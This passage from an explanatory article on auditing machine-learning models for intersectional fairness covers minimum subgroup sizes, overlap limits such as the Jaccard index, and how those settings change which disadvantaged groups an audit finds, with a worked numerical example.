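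| 1 point | 7,100 |

A minimum size based on the smallest gap the audit needs to detect is the easiest to defend, because it makes clear which gaps the audit could miss. The same reasoning shows the limitations of the other two methods. For example, an auditor who sets a fixed minimum of 50 can reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more in the smallest groups. The drawback is that someone has to decide how large a gap matters, which is a judgement about harm that statistics cannot settle. A five-point gap in missed sepsis cases, for instance, is worse than the same gap in advertising.

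### What a higher limit hides

Raising the minimum size makes each reported gap more reliable, but it can only remove groups, so the largest true gap on the list stays the same or shrinks. The same model can therefore look much less unequal. Among the COMPAS groups that Pastor and colleagues list, a minimum of 10% of the dataset keeps defendants with more than eight prior offences, whose false positive rate is 38.4%. At 15%, the remaining group with the highest rate is defendants with more than three prior offences, at 21.9%. At 30%, it is defendants under 27, at 15.5%.

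Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, study this trade-off in general by looking for the group whose outcomes differ most from the whole population's, subject to a minimum size. They assume the population consists of blocks, with everyone in a block having the same distribution of outcomes. They prove that, for any minimum size, at least one best group consists of whole blocks plus at most part of one more. The blocks don't depend on the minimum, so an analyst can find them once and then calculate the largest possible difference at every minimum size.

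Their search program approximates this on real data. They ran it on 19 datasets with minimums of 50 to 300 records and measured the difference on fresh data by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

| Dataset | Minimum 50 | Minimum 100 | Minimum 200 | Minimum 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| House | 3.61 | 3.14 | 1.56 | 1.50 |
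| California | 3.94 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 2.50 |
| Elevators | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Raising the minimum size reduces the difference more in some datasets than in others. In the Elevators data it has no effect, because the most unusual group is large anyway. In the Toxicity data, raising the minimum from 50 to 300 removes nine tenths of the difference. In a few datasets the difference grew with the minimum, perhaps because the smallest groups had looked unusual partly by chance in the data used to find them.

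This was not a fairness study. Its outcomes were numbers such as prices, and its search picks groups by their results and may join unrelated ones, while a fixed crossing rule does neither. An auditor can still use the idea by running the audit at several minimum sizes, all chosen in advance, and reporting the worst gap at each. If the worst gap is much smaller with a minimum of 100 people than with 50, readers can see that the conclusion depends on the limit.

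### The smallest minorities

The main objection to a minimum size is that it excludes the people whom discrimination may affect most. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) show how quickly crossing attributes produces small groups. Three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities or localities make 2,592 groups, which they consider a conservative number for Europe. A test set of 10,000 people would have about four per group on average. Even if all the groups were equally large, it would take nearly 130,000 people to put 50 in each.

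Himmelreich and colleagues propose a principle of "minimal justice", that the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups, such as those with a history of discrimination. They argue that the size-weighted gaps of Kearns and colleagues may violate it. If one group is ten times smaller than another, the model may treat it ten times worse and still pass. With a limit of 0.01 on the weighted gap, a group below 1% of the population has no protection. A minimum size is open to the same objection, since the standard applies in full to groups just above the cutoff but not at all to those just below it.

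With both methods, an organisation can also make its model look fairer by collecting less data about a group the model serves badly. Suppose a model is correct for 85% of people overall but only 15% of a certain group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the gap weighted by the group's share is 0.007. If the organisation collects more data and the share rises to 20%, the weighted gap is 0.14, although the model is no worse. With a minimum size of 50, an organisation can avoid scrutiny of a group by recording only 49 of its members.

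The broader groups on the list partly make up for excluding small ones. An audit that drops "Black women without insurance" for being too small still covers Black women and uninsured women, although averaging over these broader groups can hide the smaller group's problem.

### Flagging small groups instead of dropping them

A flag on a group that is too small to test, as in *KAISEN*, is more useful if it comes with the gap that the data could have revealed. KAISEN calculates this for each feature from the number of true cases in its smallest group. In its benchmark of simulated patients with 16 diseases, the gap is the largest difference between two groups in either true positive or false positive rate:

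| Feature | True cases in the smallest group | Detectable gap | Observed gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 123 | 16 points | 19 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 33 points | 11 points | 0 of 16 |
| Race | 9 | 60 points | 27 points | 11 of 16 |
| Race and insurance | 3 | 102 points | 70 points | not tested |

The third column shows that the audit had little chance of finding an 11-point gap between age groups, so the lack of a significant result for age doesn't show that the model treats all ages alike. For race combined with insurance, the detectable gap is larger than the largest possible gap. The calculation is rough, though, because race reached significance in 11 diseases with gaps less than half the "detectable" size. This is probably because those gaps lay between groups larger than the smallest one, and because the test pooled three simulated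 populations.

Flagging a group as too small prevents a false impression of safety, but the group remains unmeasured. The list of flags can also be too long to be useful, since crossing many features may produce far more small groups than large ones. The auditor can shorten it by flagging a group only if all the broader groups that contain it met the minimum size. If there are too few women in manual jobs, the auditor doesn't need to flag women in part-time manual jobs as well.

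Someone must still decide how a flagged group affects the audit's verdict. Himmelreich and colleagues offer two tests, which differ in their starting assumption. In the optimist's test, it is that the model performs well enough for every group until the data show otherwise. In the pessimist's, it is that the model doesn't. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy and the model is right about 16 of a group's 20 members. The interval runs from 65% to 95%, so the group passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's. If the model is right about 160 of 200 members, the interval runs from 75% to 85%, and the group passes both.

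The pessimist's test gives the organisation a reason to collect data, while the optimist's may discourage it. In experiments on benchmark datasets, Himmelreich and colleagues found that both scores tended to improve with more data. But they retrained the model on the extra data each time, which made it more accurate. An organisation with a finished, faulty model can't count on the same improvement.

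Their pessimist's test also has a flaw. It uses the ordinary standard error, so if the model is right about all three members of a group, the margin of error is zero and the group passes at any threshold. An interval designed for small samples, such as the Bayesian one, would fix this.

### Measuring support within each demographic group

A minimum size set as a percentage of the whole dataset favours the majority, because "white man and manager" reaches 1% far more easily than "Black woman and manager". *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by running Apriori separately for each sex, each race and each combination of the two, with a minimum of 1% within each. On US income data, one of the groups found to be at risk was Black women aged 30 to 39 in management. The model predicted low incomes for them more often than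 for other people of the same age and occupation.

Separate limits for each demographic group make the competition between groups fairer but don't reduce the standard error. If 300 people in a test set of 10,000 are Black women, a 1% limit within that group allows subgroups of three people. Lenders and colleagues add a significance test, but it relies on the same normal approximation that fails in tiny groups. Separate limits work well only in large datasets, where 1% of Black women might be several hundred people, and should be combined with a fixed minimum count. They also require someone to name the demographic groups beforehand, so the list of subgroups no longer comes from the crossing rule alone.

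### Pooling related groups

Statisticians often stabilise small-group estimates by pulling them towards a broader average, which they call shrinkage. *MESD* does this when it compares how stable a model's explanations are across groups:

adjusted value = *w* × group's value + (1 − *w*) × average, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + λ)

The constant λ sets how strongly each group's value is pulled toward the average. With λ = 50, a group of 25 people has a weight of one third on its own value and two thirds on the average, while a group of 450 has a weight of nine tenths on its own value. Applied to error rates, this would stop small groups from dominating the top of the list by chance.

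Shrinkage also hides the cases an audit most needs to find. In Kearns and colleagues' toy example, the model accepts no black women and 50% of people overall. If the test set had only 25 black women, their adjusted acceptance rate would be 33%. Shrinking towards the rate for women or for black people instead would not help, since both are also 50%. Shrinkage relies on a subgroup resembling the larger groups it belongs to, which is what an intersectional audit is meant to check.

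The amount of pooling can determine an audit's result. For the two girls in the census data, Ferrara and colleagues replaced the neutral starting assumption with several based on the training data. The top of the interval dropped from +48.8 points to between 0 and +3.7, although the test data were the same two people. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) treats how to pool, and how strongly, as an open practical question. It proposes comparing how well each option predicts data held back from the estimate, which is better than picking λ by habit. Still, pooled estimates are safer for deciding where to look next than for clearing a model, and an auditor who uses them should report the raw counts too.

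### Collecting more data

Collecting more data is the only remedy that reduces the uncertainty without assuming that groups are alike, but it can be expensive. Cutting the margin for a group of 50 from 8.3 points to 4.2 takes 150 more members. If the group makes up 0.1% of the population, finding them through random sampling would take about 150,000 more people. Recruiting directly from the group is far cheaper, but the auditor must then weight the records to match each group's true share of the population before calculating any overall rate. Someone also has to establish each person's true outcome, which may take years for a loan, and people may have good reasons not to disclose their ethnicity or sexual orientation.

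Unlabelled records, whose outcomes are unknown, are easier to get than labelled ones. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines a few labelled records with many unlabelled ones, using several models' scores to estimate how likely each outcome is. For predictions about hospital patients, this reduced the error in subgroup estimates by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using only the labelled records.

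However, those groups are broad and give the method many labelled patients to learn from. Because the method estimates outcomes from the scores, it could miss a small group in which the same scores correspond to different outcomes, such as patients whose illness all the models underestimate. An auditor can check for this by obtaining true outcomes for a few dozen members of the group and comparing them with the estimates, though this would reveal only a large error.

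## Why is the overlap between subgroups limited?

A minimum size removes groups that are too small to measure, but many of the remaining groups contain nearly the same people under different names. Crossing features produces these near-duplicates when one group is nested in another and makes up most of it. If 450 of the 500 women in a test set live in the north, "women" and "women in the north" are almost the same group. Correlated features also produce near-duplicates. A census table may record both marital status and relationship to the head of the household, so "married man" and "husband" describe mostly the same people.

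Very common values make the problem worse. In the earlier example, each of 100 diagnoses applies to 1% of patients. Combining up to three "no" answers gives 166,750 groups, and any two of them share at least 94% of all patients.

### What duplicates do to an audit

Overlapping subgroups push other findings off the top of the list. *Diverse subgroup set discovery* (Van Leeuwen and Knobbe, 2012) gives an example from car accidents in which the four highest-ranked groups are accidents with at least one death, accidents classed as fatal, accidents with at least two deaths, and accidents that caused more than material damage. Accidents at night come fifth. A reader who stops after four groups sees the same finding four times, and a search that extends only those four never combines "at night" with another condition.

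The same thing happens with real data. In one dataset of 593 records, the 100 top-ranked groups covered almost exactly the same records. Van Leeuwen and Knobbe measured this with joint entropy, the number of bits of information that a set of groups gives about which record is which. The 100 groups together carried 1.573 bits, less than the 2 bits carried by two unrelated groups that each hold half the records.

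Duplicates also distort any average over groups, because the same people count repeatedly. Suppose an audit covers four distinct groups, one with a gap of 10 percentage points and three with none. The average gap is 2.5 points. If the list contains seven versions of the group with the gap, the average rises to 7 points and the number of failing groups rises from one to seven, although the model is the same. An organisation could also lower the average by adding versions of a group that its model treats well.

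### Jaccard index and containment

Besides the Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap is containment, which divides the shared records by the size of the smaller group instead of by the number of records in at least one group. The two measures can give very different answers, as in this test set of 500 women and 500 men:

| First group | Second group | Shared | Jaccard | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
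| Women (500) | Women in the north (450) | 450 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Women (500) | Women in the south (50) | 50 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Women (500) | People in the south (100) | 50 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Married men (210) | Husbands (200) | 200 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

When one group lies entirely inside another, containment is 1, and the Jaccard index is the smaller group's size divided by the larger group's size. The Jaccard index is therefore low when one group is much smaller than the other.

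The Jaccard index is a better choice than containment for limiting overlap. Every combination lies inside each of the broader groups that define it, so a rule that considered broad groups first and limited containment would drop almost every combination. In Kearns and colleagues' toy example, the rule would keep "women" and drop "black women", and the audit would find nothing wrong. Containment is still useful as a label. A report can list "women in the south" and note that it is part of "women", so that readers don't add the two together.

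Some software uses a third measure, normalised Hamming similarity, which is the share of all records that are in both groups or in neither. Bach (2025), in *Subgroup Discovery with Small and Alternative Feature Sets*, uses it because it suits the mathematical solver in his experiments. It would be a bad limit for an audit because small groups can score high without sharing any members. In a test set of 1,000, two groups of 50 with nobody in common have a similarity of 0.9, because 900 people are in neither group, but a Jaccard index of 0.

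The Jaccard index, too, can miss redundancy, because subgroups that share no records can still give the same information. For example, if a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, with an error rate of 10% overall and 14% for women, the rate for men has to be 6%. Most readers will want to see both subgroups' rates, but they amount to one finding.

### Greedy selection

The usual way to apply a maximum overlap is greedy selection, which Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues (2021), in *What makes my queries slow?*, use to tidy up groups of slow database queries:

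1. Rank the candidates.
2. Keep the first one.
3. Drop every candidate whose Jaccard index with it exceeds the maximum.
4. Repeat with the candidates that are left.

The method is called greedy because it never reconsiders a choice, so the ranking can change how many groups it keeps. Suppose 420 of the 500 women were born in the country, and 350 of those 420 have no degree. The Jaccard index is 0.84 between "women" and "native-born women", 0.83 between "native-born women" and "native-born women without a degree", and 0.70 between "women" and "native-born women without a degree". With a maximum of 0.8, an auditor who starts with "women" drops "native-born women" and keeps the other two groups, while one who starts with "native-born women" keeps only that group.

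### Ranking by size, simplicity or gap

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, provide figures that show how much the ranking matters. They trained a model to predict which Americans earn more than $50,000 and measured its log loss, a penalty that is highest for confident wrong predictions. The overall loss was 0.35. These groups had higher losses:

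| Group | People | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 |
| Professional occupation | 4,000 | 0.45 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 |

Ranking by size gives the order in the table, and ranking by gap reverses it. Ranking by simplicity (fewest features first) leaves these groups tied because each uses one feature.

Many tools mix size and gap. Remil and colleagues describe a family of scores that multiply a group's gap by its share of the data raised to a power *a*:

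score = share*ᵃ* × gap

With *a* = 0, the score depends only on the gap. With *a* = 1, it is the size-weighted gap that Kearns and colleagues use. Remil and colleagues criticise that measure for overrating large groups with small gaps. Setting *a* = ½ doesn't change much here, as men still come first, with a score of 0.049, and people with doctorates last, with 0.024.

A subgroup's size and simplicity depend only on people's features, but its gap changes with the model, as do mixed scores like Divisi's. Ranking by gap also keeps whichever of the overlapping subgroups looks worst in the sample, which slightly exaggerates the problem. Size or simplicity is therefore the better choice for an auditor who wants a fixed rule.

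Choosing the larger group and choosing the simpler one usually give the same result for nested groups, since a broader group has fewer conditions and at least as many members. The results can differ when features are correlated. For example, "married man" is larger, with 210 members and two features, but "husband" is simpler, with 200 members and one feature. Choosing the simpler group, and using size to break ties, seems the better default because it gives readers shorter names.

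Chung and colleagues' tool, Slice Finder, uses that order too, but only among groups that already show a large and statistically significant gap, so which groups enter the ranking depends on the outcomes. Slice Finder also stops narrowing a group after flagging it. If it flags men, it will never report black men, however much worse the model treats them. It doesn't limit other kinds of overlap, so it could list both people in Germany and people with a bachelor's degree, even if many people in the data belong to both groups.

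### Where to set the maximum

Remil and colleagues warn that a high maximum overlap leaves overlapping groups on the list and a low one deletes interesting groups. They conclude that users have to find a suitable value by experiment. In the example of native-born women, an auditor who starts with the largest group keeps all three groups at a maximum of 0.85, two at 0.8 and one at 0.65.

Arithmetic gives some guidance, though. If two groups have a Jaccard index of *J*, their error rates can differ by at most 1 − *J*. At 0.8, for example, a dropped group's error rate is always within 20 percentage points of the rate in the group that displaced it. The limit is tighter when the dropped group lies inside the kept one and the kept group's error rate is low, because the dropped group can't contain more errors than the kept one. If the kept group has an error rate of 15%, these are the worst cases:

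| Maximum overlap | Highest possible error rate in a dropped group |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16.7% |
| 0.8 | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 50% |

With a low maximum overlap, a mild problem in a large group can therefore hide a severe one in a small group. A high maximum prevents this, but a limit on containment doesn't. If the model errs on 75 of 500 women, those errors could include all 50 women in the south, and the containment limit would still drop that group.

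In Kearns and colleagues' example, black women are half of all women, so the two groups have a Jaccard index of 0.5. A maximum of 0.4 would drop every combination of race and gender, and a model that accepts no black women would pass the audit. A maximum of about 0.8 removes near-duplicates with little loss. Anything below 0.5 undermines the purpose of crossing features.

These bounds apply to metrics that use everyone in a group. A false positive rate uses only people whose true outcome is negative, so the auditor should calculate the overlap among those people. Two groups can share most of their members but few of the members with negative outcomes.

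### Merging identical groups

Some groups cover exactly the same records, and an auditor can merge these without choosing a threshold. If every pensioner in the test set is over 65, "pensioner" and "pensioner over 65" are the same group. In *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied such repetition among cases of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison between two groups reverses once the data are split by a third feature. One table of seven records contained the same paradox in eight versions. In real datasets, 20.3% to 47.8% of the paradoxes they found were redundant, but this count also includes repeats that arise from correlated outcomes, so it doesn't show what share of audit subgroups would be identical.

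Merging groups that have the same members loses no information as long as the report keeps all their names. The names matter because groups that match in the test set may not match in the population, and a single pensioner aged 62 in next year's data would separate them. Merging also removes few near-duplicates, because one extra record is enough to keep two groups apart.

If a report has room for only one name for a group, the shortest is the natural choice. Van Leeuwen and Knobbe go further and delete any condition whose removal doesn't lower the group's score. Across 10,000 groups, this cut the number of conditions from 43,258 to 34,706 and slightly raised the average score. But deleting a condition can add people to the group, and the score depends on outcomes. An auditor using this method could turn "women in manual jobs" into "manual jobs" because the larger group scored at least as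 high, even if the model treated the women worse.

### Choosing a diverse set

An auditor can choose a fixed number of groups that differ from one another instead of limiting overlap between pairs. Van Leeuwen and Knobbe point out that groups can differ in their descriptions, the records they cover, or the statistical patterns within them, and that none of these standards suits every purpose. Their simplest method compares only descriptions. It skips a candidate if a group already chosen has the same score and all but one of the same conditions.

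A more thorough method gives each record a weight, which falls by 10% every time a chosen group covers that record. A candidate group's score is multiplied by the average weight of its members. A candidate whose members already belong to one chosen group keeps 90% of its score, and one whose members belong to ten keeps 35%. The user can stop at a set number of groups or when no remaining candidate reaches half the top score.

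Across four datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, 100 groups chosen this way carried 5.0 bits of information on average, compared with 1.2 bits for the ordinary top 100. The best single group was about equally strong in both lists. Van Leeuwen and Knobbe applied the penalty throughout the search, which took 60 minutes on average instead of 11. Applying it only to the finished list took 13 minutes but gave only 2.4 bits, because an ordinary search has already discarded many of the unusual groups by then, which doesn't happen in an audit that counts every candidate.

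Their scores depend on outcomes, but an auditor could use support instead. The method would then favour large groups of people whom the list doesn't yet cover, regardless of the model's outputs. However, a penalty only discourages duplicates. For example, if a near-copy of a group that scores 10 still scores about 9 after the penalty, it beats a completely different group that scores 8.

Remil and colleagues set the number of groups another way. They merge the most similar groups step by step into a tree, then cut the tree where it has as many branches as the user wants. This avoids choosing a maximum overlap, but someone still has to pick the number of branches and a group to represent each one.

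Another option is to require coverage. *Summarized Causal Explanations For Aggregate Views* (Youngmann, Cafarella and colleagues, 2024) looks for a few patterns that together explain a required share of the results. For a survey of 38,090 software developers, the tool used three patterns, including one for countries in Europe, to explain differences in pay across 20 countries. Coverage alone would be a poor rule for an audit, because "women" and "men" already cover nearly everyone.

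A decision tree avoids overlap by splitting people into separate groups. But Chung and colleagues explain that if the model has problems in two overlapping groups, the tree finds at most one of them. When they planted errors in artificial data, a search that allowed overlap located the errors more accurately than a tree did.

Any choice of overlap settings affects which groups are selected. In *Discovering Skylines of Subgroup Sets*, van Leeuwen and Ukkonen studied sets of groups whose scores could not be raised without lowering their diversity, and vice versa. They found that different trade-offs between the two produced clearly different sets. An auditor should therefore fix these settings in advance too.

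### Showing overlap instead of removing it

Exploration tools can leave duplicates on the list and show them to users. Divisi, a search tool by Sivaraman and colleagues, draws a map of how groups overlap and how much of the data they cover. In a study with 13 data scientists, participants used it to pick groups that represented distinct populations and covered most of the interesting outcomes. Showing the overlap preserves more information than limiting it, but two people can pick different groups from the same map.

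*FairVis* (2019), a visual tool for finding bias against combinations of attributes, shows similar groups side by side. Users can then see which difference in values affects performance, or combine the groups into a broader one. The tool measures similarity by comparing the groups' feature distributions instead of counting shared records. Two groups of nurses who differ only in region could count as similar even though they have no members in common. An overlap limit would keep both groups, which is the right result because such pairs are worth comparing.

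### Two descriptions, two possible causes

Dropping a near-duplicate subgroup leaves few people out of the audit, but it can hide another plausible explanation for a result. Bach warns that relying on a single description may be misleading when features are correlated, because different factors may explain the same result. His method searches for alternative descriptions of a group that use different features but cover nearly the same records. He tested it on 27 datasets, with up to three features per description and five alternatives for each group. The first alternative differed noticeably from the original group, but the next few were about as close to the original as the first was, so a group may have several plausible descriptions.

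How an audit describes a subgroup can affect what the organisation does next. In the earlier example, where 90 of the 100 nurses are women, the audit would list "nurse" and leave out sex. Suppose the model errs on 30 of the 100 nurses. The developer may look for a fault in how the model handles job titles, while a lawyer would want to know about a possible disadvantage to women.

The auditor can't tell from the data which description is better, because they differ only on the 10 male nurses. If the model is wrong about 3 of those men, the 95% interval for their true error rate is about 7% to 65%, which is consistent with almost any explanation. The auditor can list the dropped descriptions beside each group, starting with any that include a protected attribute. To find the cause, the auditor needs data on more male nurses, or a test that changes one feature at a time and checks whether the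 model's decision changes.

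## What does the whole procedure yield on a small example?

The complete procedure takes a table of people with categorical features and returns a list of audit subgroups with their gaps:

1. Before looking at any results, fix the metric, the features and their order, the maximum depth, the minimum support and the maximum overlap.
2. Cross the features. List every combination of values that uses one feature, then two, and so on up to the maximum depth.
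3. Count the people in each candidate and drop those below the minimum support.
4. Sort the remaining candidates by size, largest first. If two are the same size, the one whose features come earlier in the fixed order goes first.
5. Go down the list. Keep a candidate only if its Jaccard index with every subgroup already kept is no higher than the maximum overlap.
6. Calculate the metric for each subgroup kept and subtract the value for the whole population.
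7. Report all the gaps, along with the candidates that steps 3 and 5 dropped.

With an overall error rate as the metric, steps 2 to 5 don't depend on the model.

### The data

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 people, and the auditor knows each person's sex, region and type of job. The model makes these errors:

| | North, manual | North, office | South, manual | South, office | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
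| Women | 200 of 800 (25%) | 85 of 1,700 (5%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 165 of 2,300 (7.2%) | 500 of 5,000 (10%) |
| Men | 136 of 1,700 (8%) | 104 of 800 (13%) | 230 of 2,300 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 500 of 5,000 (10%) |

An auditor who compares women with men finds no gap in error rates, but the model is wrong about 250 of the 1,000 women in manual jobs (25%) and 250 of the 4,000 women in office jobs (6.3%). Region and job type don't show much on their own either. The error rate is 10.5% in the north and 9.5% in the south, and 12.3% for manual workers and 7.7% for office workers.

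### From 26 candidates to 16 groups

Three two-valued features give 26 candidates. With a minimum support of 5%, or 500 people, two of them fail: women in manual jobs in the south and men in office jobs in the south, with 200 people each. The other 24 go through the overlap check, here with a maximum of 0.7 and the feature order sex, region, job:

| Size | Kept | Dropped | Overlap that caused the drop |
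|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Women; men; north; south; manual workers; office workers | None | |
| 4,000 | None | Women in office jobs; men in manual jobs | 0.80 with women; 0.80 with men |
| 2,500 | Women in the north; women in the south; men in the north; men in the south; manual workers in the north; office workers in the north | Manual workers in the south; office workers in the south | 0.85 with men in the south; 0.85 with women in the south |
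| 2,300 | None | Women in office jobs in the south; men in manual jobs in the south | 0.92 with women in the south; 0.92 with men in the south |
| 1,700 | Women in office jobs in the north; men in manual jobs in the north | None | |
| 1,000 | Women in manual jobs; men in office jobs | None | |
| 800 | None | Women in manual jobs in the north; men in office jobs in the north | 0.80 with women in manual jobs; 0.80 with men in office jobs |

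That leaves 16 groups. Sorting by number of features first and size second would give the same 16. These five have the highest error rates:

| Group | People | Error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in manual jobs | 1,000 | 25.0% | +15.0 points |
| Manual workers in the north | 2,500 | 13.4% | +3.4 points |
| Men in office jobs | 1,000 | 13.4% | +3.4 points |
| Manual workers | 5,000 | 12.3% | +2.3 points |
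| Women in the north | 2,500 | 11.4% | +1.4 points |

The audit finds that women in manual jobs make up a tenth of the test set but account for a quarter of the errors, a problem that comparing women with men misses.

The list leaves out women in manual jobs in the north because they are 800 of the 1,000 women in manual jobs, and this overlap of 0.8 is above the limit. The parent group, all women in manual jobs, stays on the list and here has the same error rate, 25%. The list also leaves out the 200 women in manual jobs in the south because the group is too small, but they still count in the parent group and account for 50 of its 250 errors. A parent group's rate can mislead, though. If the model had made no errors on those 200 women, the parent group's rate would be 20%, which would understate the 25% rate in the north.

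Readers can check for this if the report gives counts as well as percentages. There are 285 errors among the 2,500 women in the north and 85 among the 1,700 of them in office jobs, which leaves 200 errors among the 800 in manual jobs. In this example, subtraction recovers every group that the two limits dropped.

### Changing the settings

The same 10,000 people and the same model give these results under other settings:

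| Minimum support | Maximum overlap | Groups kept | Highest error rate on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 | 18 | 25% (women in manual jobs) |
| 5% | 0.7 | 16 | 25% (women in manual jobs) |
| 10% | 0.7 | 16 | 25% (women in manual jobs) |
| 12% | 0.7 | 14 | 13.4% (manual workers in the north) |
| 30% | 0.7 | 6 | 12.3% (manual workers) |
| 5% | 0.9 | 22 | 25% (women in manual jobs) |
| 5% | 0.55 | 12 | 25% (women in manual jobs) |
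| 5% | 0.3 | 6 | 25% (women in manual jobs) |

Raising the minimum support from 5% to 10% has no effect, but raising it slightly further changes the conclusion. Women in manual jobs are exactly 10% of the test set, so any higher minimum excludes them, and the largest gap falls from 15 points to 3.4.

With a minimum of 12%, the audit is also misleading. Manual workers have an error rate of 13.4% in the north and 11.2% in the south, so a developer might look for a fault in the northern data. But men in manual jobs have a lower error rate in the north (8%) than in the south (10%), and women in manual jobs have the same high error rate in both. The north looks worse only because women hold 32% of its manual jobs, compared with 8% in the south. This is close to a Simpson's paradox, and the auditor can't see it without the group that the size limit removed.

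The maximum overlap mostly affects the length of the list. Women in manual jobs stay on it at any maximum from 0.3 upwards, while the number of groups grows from 6 to 24. At 0.9, the 800 women in manual jobs in the north return as a separate group with a rate of 25%, so the top two entries describe largely the same women.

The order of the features matters more when the maximum overlap is lower. Women and office workers have 4,000 people in common, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.67. At a maximum of 0.55, only one of the two groups can stay. With sex first, the procedure keeps women and men and drops office and manual workers. With job first, it drops women and men, so an audit meant to check for sex discrimination would have no figure for women as a whole. An auditor should put protected attributes first or exempt them from the overlap limit. At a maximum of 0.7, putting job first only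 replaces women and men in the south with office and manual workers in the south.

Ranking by error rate instead of size also gives 16 groups at the original settings, but it makes the result sensitive to small changes. Women in manual jobs and women in manual jobs in the north tie for first place at 25%, and their overlap of 0.8 means only one can stay. If the northern group ranks first, the 200 women in the south appear only within groups with rates of 12.3% or less. In a real sample, one extra error could decide which group ranks first.

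### What comes from pattern mining and what from fairness research

Steps 2 to 5 come from pattern mining, the search for combinations of values that occur often or behave unusually in a dataset. The crossing and the minimum support come from Agrawal and Srikant's work on shopping baskets. The overlap check is the greedy selection that Remil and colleagues apply to slow database queries, except that they rank groups by an outcome-based score. Neither method defines protected attributes or unfair treatment.

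Fairness research supplied the reason for crossing features and the metrics to compare. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) traces the reason to Kimberlé Crenshaw, a legal scholar who argued in 1989 that looking at one kind of group at a time does not capture people's experience of discrimination. Kearns and colleagues turned this argument into a test for models. Applied to error rates, their size weighting would also rank women in manual jobs first among the groups with above-average error rates. The margin is narrow, since the women's 15-point gap times their 10% share is 1.5 points, compared with 1.2 for all manual workers.

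*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) computes a metric for every combination of protected attribute values and divides the lowest result by the highest. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. In the example, comparing only women and men gives a ratio of 1, while comparing the eight full combinations gives 5% divided by 25%, or 0.2. The measure sets no minimum group size, so a tiny group can determine the result.

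Some fairness tools already use parts of the procedure. Zhou and colleagues built Fairpriori on the Apriori count, and *KAISEN* sets a minimum group size. The overlap limit is less common in fairness audits, perhaps because a short list of protected groups contains few near-duplicates.

### The closest published procedures

No published method appears to combine all seven steps in exactly this form. Two come close, but both use outcomes to choose which groups to keep.

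The earlier one is Gopher, a tool for finding the training data responsible for a model's bias (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021, *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*). It crosses features level by level with a minimum support of 5%, then estimates how much of the bias would disappear if the developer deleted each group from the training data and retrained the model. Gopher keeps a combination only if deleting it would remove more bias than deleting either of the two broader groups that formed it. It ranks the remaining groups by bias removed per record and selects from the top until it reaches a set number, skipping any group that has too large a share of its records in one already chosen.

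Gopher measures overlap by containment, which here is the share of a candidate's records that a chosen group already covers. This excludes fewer combinations than it would in a list that starts with the largest groups. Dividing by size favours small groups, so a combination can enter Gopher's list before the broader group that contains it.

The ranking has a large effect on what Gopher reports. In US income data, deleting married people removed nearly all of the gender bias, but they didn't make the top three because the group was so large, at about 47% of the records. In a set of 1,000 German bank customers, the top group was women aged 45 and over, and removing them from the training data reduced the model's age bias by 55%. That group made up exactly 5% of the data, so a minimum support of 6% would have excluded it, just as a minimum of 12% excludes women in manual jobs in the invented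 example.

The closer match is ExDis, the tool described in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*. It has both a minimum support and a maximum Jaccard index, and these are its default settings:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Minimum support | 5% |
| Maximum Jaccard index | 0.55 |
| Number of groups reported | 5 |
| Bins for each numeric feature | 10, of equal width |

With those two limits, the size-ordered procedure keeps 12 groups in the example, and women in manual jobs are still the worst.

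ExDis itself would not necessarily produce that list, because it compares two populations that the user names, such as manual workers and all workers. It looks for subgroups in which some third factor affects the two populations differently, and ranks the subgroups by the size of that difference. It also clusters similar subgroups and picks one at random to represent each cluster, so two runs on the same data can return different subgroups.

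ExDis's results on real data show that a Jaccard limit can allow nested groups. In a census survey of 1.4 million Americans, 79% of manual workers had health insurance, compared with 92% of all workers. Three of the five groups that ExDis returned were nested: people born in the US (76% of the data), those of them who live in the South (25%), and white natives born in the US who live in Texas (12%). The overlap is 0.33 between the first two and 0.49 between the last two, so all three pass. The Texas group's description includes both "native" and "born in the US" because the limit compares the people in the groups and doesn't remove redundant terms from their descriptions.

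The experiments also measured how much the overlap limit lowers the total score. An exhaustive search found the five explanations with the highest total score that the limit allowed. Without the limit, the total was 18%, 21% and 66% higher in the three datasets, but the groups overlapped heavily. ExDis's greedy selection, which is faster than the exhaustive search, reached 100% of the best permitted total in one dataset, 84% in another and 55% in the third, a survey of software developers. This shortfall matters less for a fixed rule, which isn't designed to maximise a score, but it shows that a greedily chosen list can score far below the best one allowed.

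*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* also gives advice on choosing the two limits. A user can adjust the maximum overlap until the tool returns the desired number of groups. For the minimum support, one suggestion is to plot the number of candidates against it and choose a value near the point where the number rises sharply. This keeps the search manageable but is risky for an audit. In the invented example, the number of candidates rises most sharply at 25%, from 8 to 16, and a minimum of 25% would leave out women in manual jobs.

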